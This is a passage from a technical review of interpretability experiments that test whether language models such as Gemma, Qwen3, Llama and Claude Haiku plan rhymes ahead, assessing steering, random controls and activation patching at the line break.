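Jacopin preregistered a criterion that a random draw should raise the target's probability less than tenfold, and only Gemma met it. Many draws made the common words "that" or "myself" 10 to 200 times more likely. He attributes this to steering near the output, which he says favours frequent words. He then replaced the criterion with a limit on absolute probability, and he discloses the change. The suppressed features could also have caused part of the rise, since they were present in every draw.

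This casts doubt on his weakest results. The 200-fold increase must be for "myself" in Qwen3-0.6B, because a 200-fold increase for "that" in Llama would have exceeded 0.00007. With a different transcoder in Qwen3-0.6B, the feature he chose for "myself" raised the word's probability only 5.4-fold from the same baseline. The two tests used different vector lengths and suppressed different features, but a 5.4-fold increase is well within what random vectors can produce. The four combinations with tiny effects had increases of 3.8-fold to 157-fold and no random controls of their own.

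Ten draws are also few, because a feature no different from them would still come first one time in eleven by chance. Lowering that to one in twenty requires 19 controls. The small number of draws hardly matters for Gemma and Llama, where the gaps are very large, but it does matter for the fourfold gap in Qwen3-0.6B.

### Networks with random or shuffled weights

An analysis can also produce an apparent effect where none exists. Jacopin describes his controls as part of the "dead salmon" tradition, named after a demonstration in which a standard brain-imaging analysis showed apparent activity in a dead fish. He built one version of Gemma with random weights and another in which he shuffled the trained weights within each array, which keeps their sizes but destroys what the model has learned. He then ran the same procedure with the same features on both versions, using three random seeds for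 each.

The peak disappeared when the weights were random or shuffled. The largest increase for "around" was 3.5-fold with random weights and 99-fold with shuffled weights, compared with 9,974,880-fold in the trained model. The results also varied between seeds, and in one shuffled network the highest value was not at the last token. The software therefore doesn't produce the effect on every network.

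This control is weak evidence about priming, because it also removes the feature's direct push on the output. The "around" feature points toward the trained Gemma's unembedding vector for "around". Randomising or shuffling every weight replaces that vector too, so the feature no longer favours the word. The test would therefore fail even if the direct push explained the whole effect in the trained model. Keeping the trained unembedding vectors and shuffling only the weights in the layers would be more informative. If the peak at the last token then returned, the direct push would be enough to produce it.

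The 99-fold increase is also a warning about ratios. It is larger than the effect in three of Jacopin's seven trained combinations.

### Random features in the article and verb tasks

Hanna and Ameisen used a different random baseline when they tested whether an upcoming noun affects the choice of "a" or "an". When they had changed $n$ planning features, they drew $n$ others at random from all the features active on the last token of the prompt, and either set their activations to zero or multiplied them by five. They did the same for the choice between "is" and "are".

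Setting random features to zero occasionally made the correct word less likely, but boosting them didn't help. Since boosting the planning features did help, the improvement wasn't a general result of multiplying active features by five.

The baseline matches the number of features and requires all of them to be active, whereas Jacopin's random features can be inactive. But it doesn't match how active the features are, and boosting a barely active feature fivefold adds almost nothing. If the planning features were among the more active ones, the random intervention was weaker than the planning intervention.

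Injecting features for other nouns would test the claim more directly. When the expected noun is "accountant", injecting "engineer" features should also favour "an", while injecting "therapist" features should favour "a". If both made "an" more likely, the effect wouldn't depend on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen come closest to this in their Chinese test, where they swapped the features of different nouns and the measure word often changed to match. Their random baseline doesn't cover the couplets.

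### Injecting without suppressing

A combined intervention, which suppresses one word and injects another, needs a further control because it adds at least two vectors. Jacopin turned off the suppression in three Qwen3 combinations and compared how much more likely the injected word became with and without it.

| Model and expected rhyme | Suppression and injection | Injection only |
|---|---|---|
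| Qwen3-0.6B, "-teen" | 49.5-fold | 47.5-fold |
| Qwen3-0.6B, "-ation" | 5.4-fold | 1.83-fold |
| Qwen3-1.7B, "-teen" | 16.4-fold | 1.21-fold |

In these tests, injection alone kept 96%, about 33% and about 7% of the effect. The lower two percentages overstate the effect of injection alone, because a ratio of 1 means no effect. Counting only the increase above the baseline, injection alone kept about 19% of the effect in the second combination and 1.4% in the third.

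Most of the effect in the third combination therefore came from the suppressed features, either alone or together with the injected one. These features were inactive at the last token, so suppressing them added vectors that don't represent the injected word. Anyone who saw only the combined result would credit the injected word with an effect it barely contributed to. A run with suppression only would show whether those vectors can produce the effect by themselves.

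All three effects are too small to change the text. Suppression made less difference where the injection did change the text. When Jacopin injected at the line break before a whole new line, injection alone made "around" the first word in 638 of 720 Gemma lines, and in 703 when he also suppressed the expected rhyme. In Llama, "that" came first in 478 of 540 lines with injection alone and in 470 with both.

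Lindsey and colleagues mention only injection in their description of the 25 poems. If they suppressed nothing there, injection alone was often enough to replace Haiku's own ending. The 70% would then be a more impressive demonstration of control over the ending, but less informative about whether there was an original plan to replace.

### One hand-picked feature per condition

The choice of feature changed Jacopin's results more than any other setting. In Qwen3-0.6B, with the same transcoder (16,000 features per layer), the leading feature of the rhyme group made "myself" 3.5 times more likely, while the feature closest to the word made it 33,860 times more likely. The first feature may also have promoted other words in the group, but the measurement covered only "myself".

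There is no simple rule for choosing the better feature. For the "-teen" rhyme, the feature for the whole group worked about three times as well as the one closest to the word. Automatic selection can also fail. Jacopin compared Llama's cross-layer transcoder with a per-layer transcoder, whose features each write to only one layer. Features chosen by his first ranking rule raised the target's probability by 0.986 with the per-layer transcoder but by less than a millionth with the cross-layer one. After he corrected the rule to consider every layer a feature writes to, the cross-layer transcoder reached 0.87 to 0.92. In Gemma, the automatic method failed with both kinds of transcoder, although a hand-picked feature raised its word's probability to 0.457.

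That hand-picked feature was unusual. The injected word reached a probability of at least 0.1 in only about one in 15 of his 444 earlier sweeps, which covered every alternative rhyme group he had found for each transcoder. The rate was similar for all three transcoders. The "around" example shows what an injection can do in Gemma, but a randomly chosen example would probably have shown almost no effect on the text.

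More poems don't solve this problem. Suppose a researcher tests $F$ features on $N$ poems each. If the true success rate varies between features with standard deviation $\sigma_f$, and results for a single feature vary between poems with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, the variance of the average success rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{F}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{FN}.$$

Increasing $N$ reduces only the second term. If success rates across features have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average over two features has a standard error of at least 14 points, however many poems the researcher uses. With 20 features, the minimum is 4.5 points. The Haiku test used 25 poems but only two features, so the 70% is a better estimate for "rabbit" and "green" than for planned words in general.

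Averaging over many prompts avoids relying on a single feature, and the peculiarities of individual words should largely cancel. Ma and Rui calculated their steering vectors from 100 prompts for each of ten rhyme families and tested them on held-out prompts. A suitable control would randomly reassign the prompts to rhyme families, repeat the calculation, and scale the resulting vector to the original length. This vector would come from the same prompts and procedure but would no longer represent a particular rhyme.

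## Patching in the model's own activations instead of injecting a word

An injection requires the researcher to choose a direction and a strength, and a poor choice of either can create or hide an effect. Activation patching avoids both choices. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, the donor, and records its activation at one position. This activation then replaces the one at the corresponding position in the original prompt, the recipient. If $h$ is the recipient's activation and $\tilde{h}$ the donor's, the patched activation is

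$$h' = h + 1\cdot(\tilde{h}-h) = \tilde{h}.$$

Patching is therefore equivalent to injecting the direction $\tilde{h}-h$ at a strength of 1. The direction comes from the model's own activations, so the researcher doesn't have to find a feature for the rhyme, and the resulting activation is one the model has produced. The researcher still has to choose the position, the layer and the donor prompt.

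The donor prompt should closely resemble the recipient prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives the example pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Patching between such prompts uses activations from ordinary text, whereas the older method of adding random noise can put the model into a state that did not occur in training.

An activation the model produced on ordinary text can still be off-distribution when patched into a different context. Suppose the donor's line ends on "fear" and the recipient's on "fright". After the patch, the activation at the line break comes from the line ending on "fear", but the word before it is still "fright". Later tokens can attend to both, a combination that no ordinary text would produce. The patch could therefore work through one of the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe.

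Later layers can also undo a patch made at a single layer, because they still attend to the recipient's earlier tokens and may write the old rhyme back into the line break. Patching every layer prevents this.

### Two poems that differ in one word

In his earlier study, Jacopin patched the last token of a Gemma 2 2B prompt with an activation from a different prompt that should have led to the target rhyme. This lowered the logit of the model's original prediction by 9.72, but the target never became the most likely word. Because the prompts differed in more than their rhyme, it is hard to tell which difference disrupted the prediction.

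For his stress test, Jacopin used minimal pairs of poems whose first three lines differ only in the last word of the third line, which sets a different rhyme in each poem. The third line opens a new couplet, so the fourth should rhyme with it. He replaced the activation at the line break after the third line with the one from the other poem, at one layer at a time or at every layer at once, and let the model write the fourth line. Seven pairs, three random seeds and 60 lines per run gave 1,260 lines per condition.

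With every layer patched, 11 of the 1,260 lines ended on the donor's rhyme, compared with 4 without a patch ($p = 0.12$). Patching one layer at a time produced 10 such lines. The patch also did not reduce the number of lines ending on the recipient's own rhyme, which was 384 with the patch and 357 without it.

The test could have distinguished redirection from the baseline only if at least 1.4% of lines, or about 18, were redirected. Without a patch, only 28% of Gemma's lines in these poems rhymed, so even a perfect transfer of the plan could have redirected only about that share. Those 18 lines are 5% of the number that normally rhyme, which is still a strict limit. This limit applies only to these seven pairs, and the effect could be larger in other poems.

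Two of the three controls mainly check the software. Patching a poem with its own activation changed no probability by more than $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$. Patching in the middle of a line, before the two poems differ, left the number of rhyming lines unchanged at 136 of 420. An earlier version of the code failed this second check, which exposed a defect.

The third control used a donor whose third line ended on a different word with the same rhyme. This should not change the rhyme, but the count fell from 136 to 114 of 420. The drop could be due to chance ($p = 0.11$), but the data are also compatible with a loss of up to about 11 percentage points, so this control doesn't establish that a patch at the line break is harmless.

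None of the three controls shows that this procedure can change a rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. Patching the last word of the third line would be a suitable test, since a patch there works in most other models. The result also covers only one model. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines in poems of this form, below the 15% minimum Jacopin needed to detect a redirected rhyme.

### The first word after the patch

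A patch that carried no information would also leave the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin can rule this out because the patch affected the first word of the new line. With the patch, 33 lines opened with the last word of the donor's third line, compared with 4 without it. The activation at the line break must therefore contain information about which word came before it.

The 33 lines are 2.6% of the total, whereas injecting "around" at the line break determined the first word in 98% of lines. Jacopin attributes the low figure to how little a minimal-pair patch carries. But it may instead reflect how often the model would repeat the donor's word after the donor poem itself. The line break is the last token of the prompt, so a patch that includes the last layer gives the first word the same probabilities as it has after the donor poem. If the model would repeat the donor's word 2.6% of the time there,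 the patch has transferred the whole effect.

The 33 lines show that the patch took effect and carried the identity of a word, but not whether the model used that information at later tokens, which it would have to do to change the rhyme.

### Reading the rhyme at the line break

Ma and Rui applied patching to 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They first used probes to find out where the coming rhyme can be read. Each probe is a linear classifier,

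$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b),$$

trained to predict the rhyme word from the activation at one layer and position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, and each model wrote its own second line for them. The probes learned from 1,000 couplets and were tested on the other 200.

On ordinary text, such probes got worse with distance, and eight tokens ahead they did no better than a guess based on word frequency. In couplets, the rhyme word comes eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better. In the largest model of each family, these probes also clearly outperformed probes on the first token of the new line, which is closer to the rhyme.

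This advantage grew with model size in Gemma-3, where the largest difference in accuracy at any layer rose from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, this difference was indistinguishable from zero.

A probe can succeed even if the model has no plan. If the line break attends to "fright", its activation will contain information about that word, and the probe can learn that the model often follows "fright" with "night". Ma and Rui acknowledge that the information may accumulate this way without any later computation using it.

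### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

To test whether the models use the information, Ma and Rui patched activations between five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word: "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", "grief" and "pain", and "fright" and "fear". The words in each pair are close in meaning, so a change of topic is unlikely to explain a change of rhyme. This is an advantage over vectors averaged across rhyme families, which may carry a theme along with the sound.

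The prompts also include the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the line break is not the last token. A patch there can affect the rhyme only through attention. It can't work by changing the second line's first word, as the patch in Gemma 2 2B did.

They sampled 20 lines per pair. With all layers patched at once, the share of lines that ended on the donor's rhyme was:

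| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
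| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied substantially on the line break. The 7% rate in three of the Qwen3 models may come from accidental rhymes, and comparing it with the rate in unpatched lines would settle this.

The two figures for Gemma-3-27B add up to more than 100% because patching the last word also changes the information that the line break receives from it. When patching one layer at a time, the last word determined the rhyme in the early layers. Around layer 30 its effect dropped sharply, while the effect of the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. The peak is uncertain because there were only five pairs (the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%), and it varied between pairs from 40% to 90%.

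In Gemma, the comma between the last word and the line break is a separate token. Patching the activations at the comma had almost no effect at any layer. This position is a good control because it is next to the line break and received activations from the same donor.

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break. They ranked heads in layers 27 to 45 by their attention weight from the line break to the last word, which was between 0.95 and 0.99 for the top three. Patching the outputs of one, two or three heads at the line break had almost no effect, but patching five heads in layers 28 and 30 produced the donor's rhyme in 46% of lines.

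A stricter version isolates the path from the last word to the line break. The researchers patched only the last word and recorded what each attention head then wrote at the line break. They then ran the unchanged prompt, substituting only those recorded outputs. With the same five heads, 57% of lines took the donor's rhyme, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at layer 33. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. Adding more heads eventually weakened the effect, and with fifteen heads 32% of lines took the donor's rhyme. The additional outputs may interfere with the rest of the computation.

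### The same test with added vectors

As a cross-check, Ma and Rui repeated the test by steering with mean-difference vectors at a strength of 1.5. They found the same handoff in Gemma-3-27B and no effect at the line break in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, as described in the section on positions.

In Gemma, steering at a strength of 1.5 overshoots the average activation for the new rhyme. Patching doesn't overshoot, and it still changed the rhyme in most lines, so changing the rhyme doesn't require an exaggerated activation. Steering changed the rhyme more often, at 85% to 95% compared with 63% for patching at the best single layer. The overshoot may explain the difference, but so may differences in the prompts, or the averaging used in steering, which removes peculiarities of individual lines.

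In the other two models, patching addresses the opposite objection, that steering might have failed at the line break because the averaged vector represented the rhyme poorly. A patch contains everything the model had stored at that position, and patching failed too.

### Positive and negative cases

| Model | Patching at the line break | Other interventions at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | No detectable effect | No redirected rhyme from injected features |
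| Gemma2 9B | No published test | Pronounced effect of mean differences |
| Gemma-3, 1B to 12B | 0% to 1% | No pronounced effect of mean differences |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | Strong effect of mean differences in two studies |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | 1% to 7% | No pronounced effect of mean differences |
| Llama-3, 1B to 70B | 0% to 2% | No pronounced effect of mean differences |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No published test | 70% of lines ended on the injected word |

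Jacopin suggests that his negative result may be due to model size, with planning at the line break appearing somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Haiku. But the result for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model already showed that size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Model family doesn't explain it either, because three smaller Gemma-3 models also make no use of the line break.

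Maar and colleagues could steer Gemma2 9B's rhyme from the line break, which is odd because patching had no effect in the larger Gemma-3-12B. Their finding rests on mean differences with an overshoot. Anyone could check it with a minimal-pair patch because the model's weights are public, whereas only Anthropic could run such a patch on Haiku.

When researchers have tried more than one method on the same model, the results agree. The Qwen3 results also fit the circuits that Hanna and Ameisen traced in models up to 14 billion parameters. Those circuits retrieve the rhyme from the first line shortly before the model has to produce it. A model that works this way doesn't need a copy of the rhyme at the line break.

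This agreement makes several of the earlier objections less plausible. A badly chosen feature or strength can't explain why patching failed in the smaller models. Late-layer injection, which had made some of Jacopin's feature tests uninformative, can't explain it either, because he also patched every layer. In Gemma-3-27B, simple priming is an unlikely explanation for the new rhyme, because nobody supplied a vector for the word that ended the line. Damage doesn't explain the new rhyme, since it would not favour the donor's rhyme.

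### A copy of the last word

A patch at the line break carries everything stored there, including the identity of the previous word. Three of the five heads that carry the effect in Gemma-3-27B attend almost exclusively to that word. These heads may just copy "the line ended on *fear*" to the line break, and the model may retrieve it from there at later tokens when a rhyme is due. The patched model would then rhyme with "fear" without having chosen an ending in advance. The handoff to the line break would still be real, but it would transfer the constraint on the ending rather than a chosen word.

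Minimal pairs can't separate these possibilities, because the last word and the rhyme change together. Two lines that end on the same word but lead to different rhyme words could separate them. For example, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" tends to lead to "rabbit", and the same line about a cigarette might lead to "habit". If patching the line-break activations from the cigarette line into the carrot line changed the ending from "rabbit" to "habit", those activations would have to encode more than the last word. The extra information might be only the topic, so the researcher would also have to check whether line-break activations from an unrhymed text about cigarettes have the same effect.

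Ma and Rui raise the related doubt that the information at the line break may influence the rhyme only when someone patches it in, without the model relying on it in normal use. In an attention-blocking test by Maar and colleagues, Gemma3 27B could still complete couplets when it couldn't attend to the line break. That position evidently isn't necessary, although the model may use it when it's available.

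The same redundancy weakens the negative results, because later tokens can still attend to the old rhyme word in the text. Gemma 2 2B could hold a usable copy of the rhyme at the line break even if patching there has no effect. To test for such a copy, a researcher could patch the line break while preventing the second line from attending to the last word of the first.

Counting rhymes in finished lines can also miss a weak influence. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends measuring the difference between two logits, partly because probabilities can hide components that work against an answer. In a couplet, the researcher would fix the words of the second line and compare the logit of a word that fits the donor's rhyme with that of a word that fits the recipient's. If the rise from 4 to 11 lines in Gemma 2 2B is more than chance, the patch nearly tripled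 the odds of the new rhyme, and the logit difference should show this effect with far fewer samples.
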